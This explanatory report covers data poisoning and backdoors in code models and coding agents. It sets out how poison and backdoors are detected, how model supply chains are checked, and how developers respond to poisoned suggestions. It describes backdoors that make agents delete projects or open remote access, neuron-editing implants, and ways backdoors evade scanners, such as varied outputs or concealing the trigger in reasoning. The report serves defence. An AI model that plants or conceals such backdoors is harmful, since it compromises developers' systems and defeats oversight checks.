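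The method has to be part of training from the start, so a team cannot add it to a model it has already downloaded. Even if the model's builder included tags, an attacker could fine-tune the model to give false ones and publish the altered copy. A team that relies on the tags still needs to check the model's hash and signature.

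## How well can poisoned data and poisoned models be detected?

Builders can look for poison in the training set or in the finished model. Statistical tests on the data work fairly well when the poisoned samples share an unusual trigger, but they miss most poison that has no trigger and is simply insecure code with an ordinary description. Two model scanners from 2026 flagged most of the poisoned models in their own tests, though each covers only some kinds of attack. Poison is rare, so even an accurate detector is likely to raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

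### Three ways to spot odd samples

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both depend on a model's internal representations. A representation is the long list of numbers that the model computes for a piece of code, and samples the model treats alike have similar representations. If a model is trained on hundreds of poisoned samples that contain the same trigger, it learns to respond to the trigger, and the samples' representations tend to shift in the same direction.

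To find that shift with spectral signatures, a builder:

1. trains a model on the suspect data
2. runs every sample through the model and records its representation
3. subtracts the average representation from each one
4. finds the direction in which the results vary most
5. scores each sample by how far it lies along that direction, and removes the highest scorers

A sample with representation *r* gets the score ((*r* − *r̄*) · *v*)², where *r̄* is the average representation and *v* is the direction of greatest variation. Researchers usually remove 1.5 times as many samples as they think are poisoned. For code, they often use ten directions instead of one, because a trigger's effect may not lie along a single direction.

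Activation clustering also starts with a model trained on the suspect data, but uses only the activity in its last layer. The builder reduces each sample's activity to a few numbers and uses software to sort the samples into two groups. The idea is that the model relies on the trigger in a poisoned sample and on the content in a clean one, so the two kinds should end up in different groups. But the software produces two groups even when none of the samples are poisoned.

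Naturalness tests rely on code being repetitive enough for a language model to predict much of it. ONION, a test designed for ordinary text, looks for words that make a passage much less predictable. Suppose a function that sorts dates contains a variable called "purple_anchor_77". The function becomes far more predictable without that name, so the test flags the name. An insecure database query would probably pass, because such queries are common in public code.

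*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports that spectral signatures often outperformed activation clustering and ONION in earlier comparisons. It also cites an experiment in which people found only 4.45% of the poisoned samples, so reading the code is not a reliable substitute.

### Results on poisoned code

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, tested two of these methods on familiar kinds of trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned. Activation clustering caught 40% to 100% of the poisoned samples, depending on the model and trigger, and wrongly flagged up to 26% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures caught 23% to 82% and wrongly flagged 2% to 6%.

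Poison without a trigger is harder to find. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure Python code in a 1,200-sample training set with insecure code that did the same job, and left the descriptions unchanged. The table compares Semgrep, the static analysis tool from the earlier cleaning experiment, with spectral signatures on three small models.

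| Method | Poison found, 5% poisoned | Correct alarms, 5% poisoned | Poison found, 20% poisoned | Correct alarms, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 28% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 8% | 7% | 12% | 25% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 10% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Semgrep | 58% | 30% | 62% | 80% |

Activation clustering was erratic. One version flagged 61% of the samples in a dataset that contained no poison, while another flagged 1%. When there was poison, usually no more than 30% to 50% of the flagged samples were actually poisoned.

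Semgrep did best because it looks for insecure code directly, whether or not the sample is unusual. At the 5% level it found 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. The poisoned samples contained well-known types of flaw, which favored Semgrep because it has rules for them. All three models had roughly 200 million parameters or fewer, so a larger model's representations might better separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

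Le and colleagues tested whether different settings would improve filtering with spectral signatures. They poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of a Python dataset with three kinds of trigger, filtered it with 28 settings, and used the remaining data to retrain models that describe code. In one case, the attack still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time with the best ones. In another, it worked 99% of the time even with the best settings.

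The best settings depended on the poisoning rate, which a builder does not normally know. Using many directions was much better at 1%, and using few was slightly better at 5% and 10%. Le and colleagues identified the best settings by measuring how often the attack still worked, which a builder cannot do without knowing the trigger.

### What an alarm is worth

In the table above, Semgrep found about the same share of the poison at both levels, but the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 30% to 80%, mainly because there was four times as much poison to find. A real crawl would contain far less poison.

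In a hypothetical example, a builder has one million files, 250 of them poisoned. A detector catches 90% of the poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files | 225 | 25 |
| Clean files | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

Only about 2% of the alarms are correct, so an alarm is very weak evidence against a file's author. Checking every flagged file would take one person roughly 340 hours at two minutes each. A builder with plenty of data can instead delete all the flagged files and lose only 1% of the collection. This is usually a good choice unless the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of code. If the detector often flags encryption code, for example, the model would lose many of the examples it needs to learn encryption.

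A builder could add a second detector with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the builder removes only the files that both detectors flag, about two-thirds of the removed files are poisoned, but nearly 50 poisoned files remain. Removing every file that either detector flags leaves only two or three poisoned files, but also removes about 20,000 clean ones.

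### When is leaving 25 files good enough?

Removing 90% of the bad code is a large improvement against accidental flaws, where the share of bad code matters. The 25 files left are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the largest pretraining experiments, but more than the nine that succeeded in one small fine-tuning experiment. A builder training a large model from scratch therefore has more reason to accept those 25 files than a team fine-tuning on 10,000 samples.

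An attack can work even when filtering leaves only a little poisoned data. Le and colleagues also poisoned 1% of the data for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, then filtered it. Less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned, so the filter must have caught more than 90% of the poison. The attack still worked 12.5% to 100% of the time, depending on the trigger and settings. Every success rate was a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests that the team had few test cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

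In the main experiments, the share of poison a detector caught correlated only weakly with whether the attack failed (0.31, where 1 is perfect). The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly, at 0.76. For builders choosing between detectors, a more useful comparison is therefore how much of the data left after filtering is still poisoned.

In practice, the builder would not know that 25 poisoned files remained. With 225 correct alarms, the detector could have caught 90% of 250 poisoned files or 9% of 2,500. To estimate how much the detector misses, a builder can add known poisoned samples to a copy of the data and count how many the detector finds. The estimate applies only to poison of the same kind as the added samples.

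### Scanning a code model from the outside

A team that downloads a model or pays for access to one usually has no training set to check. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which prompts the model and examines its output. CodeScan relies on a side effect of poisoning. Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the attacker's code, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger.

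To test a model with CodeScan, the user chooses a type of flaw, such as disabled certificate checks, and supplies 20 ordinary pieces of code, each cut off just before the line where the flaw could appear. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of all 20 and has the model continue them. It then compares the continuations line by line, ignoring names and values. If they share no dominant structure, CodeScan tries the next token in the vocabulary. If they do share one, it uses OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to judge whether the shared code has the chosen flaw, and reports the model as poisoned if it does.

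That last check is necessary because harmless code is repetitive too. After the word "month", for example, a code model may list January, February and March regardless of the prompt. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, looks for repeated text without checking whether it is dangerous. It raised false alarms on 19 of 27 clean code models.

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on the same 27 clean models and on 84 poisoned ones, all with about 7 billion parameters. They had poisoned 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, using one of three types of flaw. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, recovered the attacker's code from 81 of them, and raised two false alarms on the clean ones. Scanning a poisoned model took just under an hour on average. They also report good results on six larger models, with up to 34 billion parameters.

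Two false alarms in 27 is 7.4%, but with so few clean models the true rate could be from about 1% to 24%. That rate also covers checking for only one type of flaw. If each check had a 7.4% chance of a false alarm and the errors were unrelated, checking for ten types would flag about half of all clean models.

CodeScan would miss a model poisoned with a flaw the user did not think to check for. It also cannot distinguish poisoning from insecure code that a model learned to write from ordinary examples. Even clean models often wrote code that opens a service to every network connection on a machine, because many tutorials do the same, so the team told GPT-5 mini to ignore the most common form of this flaw. A user deciding whether to adopt a model may still want to know that it writes such code.

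The results also depend on how well GPT-5 mini recognises flaws. The team tested this with 300 samples of disguised vulnerable code, half of them written to fool GPT-4. Without being told what to look for, GPT-4 recognised the flaw in 12% of the samples written to fool it and 36% of the rest, while GPT-5 mini recognised about 95% in both groups.

### Searching a model's files for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that tries to recover the trigger itself in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, including the marker that opens the user's turn, and has it continue under 510 different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger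 in them. The scanner then collects recurring pieces of text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

Next, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it:

*L* = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

*A* measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. *H* mainly measures the randomness of the output, and *D* measures how likely the model is to produce the same output as it would without the candidate. The other three symbols are weights. A real trigger tends to lower all three measures, because the model handles it almost separately from the prompt and switches to the attacker's behaviour. The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on further prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

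The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose trigger produced one fixed sentence, and five of the six whose trigger produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The scanner does not need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could set off the backdoors it studied.

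These conditions favoured the scanner, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and the trigger was always a fixed piece of text. A model would probably memorise much less from a few hundred poisoned files in a large crawl, so the scanner would have less to recover.

Some triggers are a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The test covered the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete scanner.

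Qin, Hua and colleagues also had difficulty with triggers defined by meaning. They recovered such triggers from toy models but not in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that enables a poisoned model to output its own trigger, but only a team that can retrain the model could use this method.

| | CodeScan | Microsoft's scanner |
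|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Prompts and output | The model's files |
| What the user must supply | The types of flaw to check, with 20 prompts for each | A way to measure the harmful behaviour |
| Poisoned models flagged | 84 of 84 | 36 of 41 with a fixed sentence, 5 of 6 with insecure code |
| False alarms on clean models | 2 of 27 | 0 of 13, for fixed sentences |

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but this is true only of the search for candidates. The final test used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that did something else, such as leaking a customer's details, would need its own measure.

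### Backdoors that write varied insecure code

A backdoor that always produces the same sentence is fairly easy to recognise. When a backdoor produces insecure code, the output changes with the prompt because the code still has to do what the developer asked. In Microsoft's experiments, the attention pattern and the drop in randomness were both weaker for insecure code. Microsoft says such triggers are harder to reconstruct and recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

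Deciding whether a backdoor has activated is also harder. The scanner counts a candidate as a trigger if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. No candidate can meet that threshold if the model already writes vulnerable code more than half the time. In an earlier version of the experiment, the backdoored models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of tests without any trigger.

One of the five detections is also open to question, because the phrase that the scanner recovered did not resemble the real trigger and looked like a fragment of a database command. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose version of the trigger. It may instead have led the model to write database code, which is often insecure.

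CodeScan handles some variation because it compares code structure and ignores names and values. When Yan and colleagues trained a model to write the same flaw in three structurally different ways, CodeScan found two and missed the third. The variety also made the attack less reliable. Even with the trigger present, the model produced the missed version as its first output on only one of 20 prompts. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a backdoor that is hard to detect and one that works often, though one model is little evidence for a general rule.

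### Attacks that a detector has not seen

Most of these methods look for a side effect of poisoning, such as a repeated phrase, an odd name or an unusual representation. A new attack may not have the same side effect. Ye and colleagues tested four detectors on two code models. On average, the detectors caught 52% to 66% of poisoned samples of known kinds but only 18% to 21% of a new kind.

Published results can also make a detector look better than it is, because its developers often choose the settings and thresholds using the same attacks on which they report its accuracy. A detector can do poorly when conditions change. In tests by Yan and colleagues, BAIT, the strongest earlier scanner for general language models, recovered the attacker's code from only 36 of 84 code models, even when they gave it the first token.

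Once a detector is public, attackers can also run it on their own samples and change them until they pass, while its developers cannot test it on attacks that do not exist yet. Developers can get a more realistic estimate of how well it detects new attacks by leaving one family of attacks out while they tune it and reporting the results on that family separately. A builder who keeps the training data can scan it again when a better detector appears.

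## What should a team check before building on someone else's model or dataset?

A team that downloads a model needs to know whether the files can run code on its computers and whether the model has learned harmful behaviour. A safe file format removes most of the risk from harmful files. No check can rule out harmful learned behaviour, but a team can reduce the risk by finding out where the model came from and testing it under the conditions in which the team will use it.

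### Files that run code when they load

A saved model consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats can also hold instructions. Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can add a call that downloads malware, for example. Python runs that call while loading the file, before anyone has typed a prompt, and the model may work normally afterwards.

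Weight-only formats, such as safetensors, store only a model's weights, or learned parameters, and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file in one of these formats runs no code from it. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance backed by agencies from eight countries, recommends these formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides. If a model exists only as a pickle file, a team can use a loading option that accepts weights and rejects most function calls, or convert the file to a safer format. The conversion has to load the original file, so it should be done only on an isolated machine.

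Model-sharing sites scan uploads for dangerous files, but the scanners miss some. NCSC New Zealand cites 2025 research in which malicious model files still reached popular sites without triggering their security checks. The guidance gives no miss rate, which would be hard to calculate because undetected files can't be counted. A weight-only format is therefore stronger evidence of safety than a clean scan.

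A model can also come with code. Some models need custom Python files to run, and the widely used Transformers library will execute them if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that works entirely through such files. While a team fine-tunes the model on its own computers, the code searches the training data for random-looking secrets, such as keys, and prepares the model to reveal them later. The attacker does not need to tamper with the weights, so a safe weight format would not protect a team that runs the code.

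A safe file format also doesn't protect against harmful behavior that comes from the weights themselves. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safetensors and file scanners address only code that runs when a model is loaded.

### Coding agents that carry a hidden command

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, can let an attacker run code on a user's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same month by a team that included three of the same researchers, measures the danger from checkpoints. The team altered two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, so that an agent using either model issued a harmful command when it read a trigger, for example in a project file. Depending on the version, the command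 deleted the project, sent the attacker a copy of every later command, or let the attacker connect to the computer.

The attack needed far more poisoned data than most earlier experiments did. The team used about 2,400 clean recordings of an agent at work and added varying numbers of poisoned ones. With up to about 240 poisoned recordings, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data but never in unfamiliar repositories. With about 600, it worked in those repositories 33% to 63% of the time, and with about 1,200, it worked 84% to 95% of the time. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 recordings, but they tested their agents on tasks like those in the training data.

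These numbers are somewhat reassuring for a team that adds a small outside dataset to its own data, but not for a team that downloads a finished model, because the model's maker could have trained it on any amount of poisoned data.

At first, planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary tasks. After the team gave them a short round of reinforcement learning, the backdoor worked 96.2% of the time in the smaller model and 83.8% in the larger one. The table shows how these final versions scored on two tests of coding agents.

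| Model and test | Original | With backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion parameters, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.3% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the extra training recovered most or all of the lost performance. For the larger model, this is true only if tasks that timed out are excluded. With those tasks included, the model still scored seven points below the original on SWE-bench Verified. A careful team might notice the gap but would probably not suspect a backdoor, because fine-tuning on clean data can also lower scores. The study cites earlier work in which small code models lost about five points that way.

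The backdoor also worked in agent software that the researchers had not used to create the training data. Its success rates for the two models were 97% and 91% in Claude Code, where the recordings came from, 74% and 77% in a program called Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex. The researchers also built a version that depended on a tool in Claude Code. When the tool was available, this backdoor worked 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one, but it never worked without the tool or in Pi. A team that tests a model in one program and uses it in another could miss such a backdoor.

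The altered models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, so a team that saves that reasoning might notice it. Other research suggests that an attacker could train a model not to mention the trigger.

### How cheaply can someone alter a model?

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). She lectures in security at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate at Semgrep, which makes a static analysis tool (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026).

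Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept that style even when she told it to stop. She then used ten training examples to teach it to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The model regularly wrote the flaw in response to new requests and in subjects the examples had not covered. She found larger models easier to change than smaller ones.

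Ten examples is very few, but Paxton-Fear chose all the fine-tuning data herself. An attacker who slips ten files into another team's dataset has to overcome the influence of the rest of the data. Antipov does not give a success rate or name the model. He calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model writes the flaw in response to ordinary requests, a team could find it by running static analysis on a sample of the code it generates.

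A model that misbehaves only on certain projects is harder to catch. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes altered code models that behaved normally on every task tested outside the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When asked to change the kernel, they added potentially malicious code every time. One person made them on a single graphics card, training each for between 14 minutes and a few hours.

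An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model, can plant one in an agent. The method, Lazarus, requires access to the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a stolen account or compromised storage system could provide this access, so models a company trains for itself are also at risk. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

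### An intake procedure

A team can reduce these risks by putting every outside model through the same steps before anyone uses it:

1. Verify the publisher. Follow a link from the developer's own website, since anyone can register a similar name on a model-sharing site.
2. Fix the exact version. Download it by commit ID, record a hash of every file and keep a copy.
3. Check the signature, if the publisher provides one.
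4. Refuse remote code, and choose a weight-only format.
5. Load the model on an isolated machine that holds no real passwords or customer data.
6. Compare the model with its parent, the model its maker started from.
7. Keep the last approved version ready to use.

The steps follow the eight-country guidance, Microsoft's advice and the experiments above, but none of them measured how many bad models the whole procedure would stop.

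A well-known publisher is a good sign, but its repositories can still contain malicious files. StepSecurity, a software security company, analysed an attack on Microsoft in which someone used a compromised publishing token to upload a package to Python's public package index. On 5 June 2026 the attacker used a contributor's account linked to that upload to add malicious files to one of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. The files ran code when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool or editor, even if the developer installed nothing. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. A team should therefore look through a model's repository as plain text, on the isolated machine, before opening it in a coding agent.

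Using a fixed version of a model or dataset protects a team from changes an attacker makes later. Software that always fetches the latest version will also fetch a malicious update. NCSC New Zealand recommends keeping a register of approved versions and testing each new version before adding it. The same precautions apply to the software that loads the model or dataset. In 2024 an attacker compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

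### What model signing proves

A downloaded model is usually a folder containing the weights, often in several parts, along with settings, a tokenizer, and a template that formats conversations for the model. To sign the folder, the publisher calculates a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a file called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. The team recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a listed file since the manifest was signed. The manifest should include the template, because changing it can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

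As with a published hash, the team must get the public key from somewhere other than the download page. Some signing systems avoid long-lived keys, so there is no stored key to steal. The publisher logs in to an account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs with it. The system then adds the signature to a public log, which the publisher can monitor for signatures it did not make.

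Signing would expose a Lazarus edit if someone made it after the publisher signed the model, but not if they made it before.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the parent model's signature no longer matches the result. The team should sign its own version and record which parent it started from. It should also check the signature again whenever its servers load the model, because an attacker may gain access to the company's storage long after the download.

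### Comparing a model with its parent

According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises teams to check each checkpoint against the model it is supposed to come from, both before they put it to use and whenever they update it. One simple method is to calculate how much each vector, or row of weights, has changed:

*d* = ‖*w′* − *w*‖ / ‖*w*‖

Here *w* is a vector in the parent, *w′* is the same vector in the new model, and the bars denote length. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while Lazarus tends to make large changes to a few vectors, so a few very high values of *d* would be a warning sign. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can also spot such edits when asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights.

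The comparison works best when a publisher claims to offer an exact copy, because any difference is then suspicious. It is less informative for openly modified models. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. All of them differ from their parent models, so a difference is little evidence of a backdoor. A backdoor planted through fine-tuning may also look much like ordinary fine-tuning.

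The team should therefore compare behaviour as well. It can give both models the same tasks on the isolated machine, scan the code they write, and record every command and attempted network connection. It can also put fake passwords in the test project to see whether an agent tries to send them anywhere, and run the backdoor scanners described earlier.

If the new model completes 300 tasks without doing anything harmful, the team can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than 1% of similar tasks. But AISLE's models would have passed if none of the 300 tasks involved the Linux kernel. The team should therefore test on its own repositories, in the agent software it plans to use and with the same tools switched on. Even then, a rare trigger may never appear. If the parent model contains the same backdoor, the two models might also behave identically.

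### Checking a fine-tuning dataset

A team that downloads a dataset can verify its publisher, version and hashes, then examine the contents in quarantine. But a dataset that looks harmless in a test can still cause trouble when the team mixes it with other data.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers (answers at odds with its intended values) 7% of the time, about as often as the original model. The team then added clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that cheating made up only 20% of the mixture. The rate rose to 16% when the prompt contained the grading-script instruction, but did not change when it contained an ordinary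 one.

The researchers' explanation is that the model tends to link the bad behaviour to the task because the two always appear with the trigger in the poisoned examples. When clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the bad behaviour, the model links the behaviour to the trigger instead. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, and the main example did not measure insecure code. The results still give a team good reason to test its model after training on the final mixture, and again if it adds more data.

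The team could also train a second copy without the downloaded dataset and give both copies the same tests. If only the copy trained with the dataset misbehaves, the team has reason to inspect that dataset. NCSC New Zealand recommends a similar comparison between models trained on different subsets of data, though it warns that the cost may be too high for less risky uses.

### Replace a suspect model or repair it?

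Replacing a suspect model is safer than repairing it. NCSC New Zealand suggests that pruning (removing some of the weights) or fine-tuning can reduce some attacks, for example by breaking up malware hidden in the weights. But a learned backdoor can survive more training. In the smaller model that Syros and colleagues tested, the backdoor succeeded 96.2% of the time after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, compared with 94.8% without it. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran, but no single adjustment worked across a whole model family without breaking the models. Adjustments based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger.

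To switch back quickly from a bad model, a team needs the previous model, its settings and the software that ran it. The team should also store its own fine-tuning data separately, so that it can repeat the fine-tuning on a different base model. Switching back does not remove code that the bad model has already written. If the team records which model version it used for each code change, it can find that code and review it.

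### Questions to put to a supplier

The table adapts the "key questions" in the eight-country guidance and adds several about the model's history. The right-hand column is based on a judgement about what suppliers can know, not on a survey.

| Question | Can a supplier answer it now? |
|---|---|
| Which files make up this version, and what are their hashes? | Yes |
| Does the model load from a weight-only format, without custom code? | Yes |
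| Who can change the published files, and how do you protect their accounts? | Yes |
| Which exact version of which model did you start from? | Yes, if the supplier kept a record |
| Which datasets did you train on? | Usually for its own training, often not for the parent's |
| How did you check that nobody had tampered with the data? | It can describe its checks, but not prove that they found everything |
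| Can an outsider rebuild the model from your data and code? | Rarely |
| Can you prove that the model has no backdoor? | No |

A supplier that fine-tuned someone else's model may be unable to name all the model's training data, because the original builder may never have disclosed it.

Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos said on the company's research blog that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", as Pogorelec reports. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) goes further, arguing that the tools to detect tampering reliably do not yet exist, and calls for independent auditors and provenance standards. Semgrep sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects to Semgrep's emphasis on reverse engineering and argues that buyers need a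 verified history of each model, training that others can reproduce, and files that reveal tampering. Both articles call for better evidence of where models come from.

A paying customer can write some of these demands into a contract, including prompt notice of security incidents, a right to audit, and continued access to older versions. An individual who uploads a free model is unlikely to agree to these terms. If that person can't say which model they started from, the team has nothing to compare the download with and should choose another model.

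## Do developers notice insecure suggestions, and does awareness help?

A model that passes every intake check can still suggest insecure code, and the developer reading it may be the last person able to reject it. In most studies, developers accepted insecure code even when they had a background in security. In one randomised trial, telling developers exactly what to secure made a large difference. Researchers often recommend training, but none of the trials described here measured whether it leads developers to write safer code.

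### A poisoned tool in the laboratory

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied how developers respond to a poisoned coding tool. The study began with an online survey of 238 people, about nine in ten of them students, though most had done some paid programming. About half said they always or often trusted completion tools, which suggest the next piece of code as a developer types. Only 12% said the same of code generators, which write whole passages from a description in English. People who distrusted the tools mostly complained that the code was wrong or did not do what they needed, and only three mentioned security. In a later email follow-up, 92% of those who replied did not know what poisoning attacks were.

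The survey also tested whether people could find flaws in two short pieces of code. In one, 41% found a mistake in the handling of a secret key, and in the other, 18.5% found an encryption mistake. Only 8% found both, although 82% said they had some experience with computer security.

For the laboratory study, the team recruited 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' experience. Ten used a chat-style generator, ten used a completion tool and ten had no AI tool. Each group included four people who worked mainly in cybersecurity. Both tools ran on a 6.1-billion-parameter version of CodeGen that the team had poisoned with TrojanPuzzle, the attack described earlier. The developers did not know about the poisoning.

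Each developer wrote three short pieces of Python code to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up a website's address by running a system command. The triggers were terms people naturally use in these requests, such as "sql query". The poisoned suggestions contained four flaws, including the weak ECB encryption mode and a database query like the one in the student's script. The table shows how many developers submitted code with each flaw.

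| Flaw | No AI tool | Poisoned completion tool | Poisoned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Database query open to attack | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| System command open to attack | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the generator group, 33 of the 34 flaws came directly from the poisoned suggestions. Most of these developers typed a short request, skimmed the code and checked that it worked. Developers with the completion tool usually searched the web first, and the tool had little to suggest once they had pasted in a finished example.

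The group without a tool did better on encryption partly because four of its members found the same web page, which had a secure example. Most of the group also ran the system command safely, because Python's default setting is safe. In all three groups, security depended heavily on which code the developer happened to copy.

The security specialists did no better than the others. Across the two groups with tools, their code contained 25 of a possible 32 flaws (78%), compared with 33 of 48 (69%) for everyone else. Most already knew about the security problems, but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. One specialist had chosen a secure encryption mode, then ran into an unrelated error. While fixing it, he accepted the tool's suggestion to switch to ECB.

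### What the experiment did not test

No group used a clean AI tool, so the comparison mixes the effect of poisoning with the effect of using a generator at all. CodeGen sometimes wrote insecure code even before anyone poisoned it. The problem is clearest in the database task, where nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote a vulnerable query, the same number as in the generator group. The poisoned generator changed the source of the flaw but not how common it was. The one developer without a tool who wrote a safe query said they did so by accident while removing errors.

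Oh and colleagues recommend special training for developers, but they did not train any of the groups to test whether it works. They base the recommendation partly on a few participants who were more careful. One of these, a specialist with a year's programming experience, repeatedly asked the generator for more secure code and avoided two of the four flaws. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether training would help developers who are less careful to begin with. The specialists' results suggest that general security knowledge is not enough.

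The participants came from only three companies, all of which had worked with the researchers or had personal connections to them. The tasks were unrelated to their jobs, and more of them regularly used C or C++ than Python. They worked alone under time pressure, with no colleague to review the code before they submitted it. The model is also old and small by current standards.

### Do ordinary AI tools make code less secure?

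*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two early studies of unpoisoned tools that reached different conclusions. Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, and found that those with an OpenAI model produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks, and found that those with a similar OpenAI model wrote less secure code and were also more likely to believe it was secure. The tasks may explain much of the difference, because a shopping list program gives a model fewer chances to suggest bad encryption.

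Newer studies find little overall difference in security between code written with and without AI. Jost and colleagues asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build a login system and a page for managing web links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The team scored the working submissions from 0 to 5 for security. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant.

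Gemini seemed to help with some flaws. About 40% of the developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with about 19% of those who had it. But in every group, more than 90% failed to protect against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send unintended requests. People with more programming experience wrote slightly more secure code, but security experience made no significant difference.

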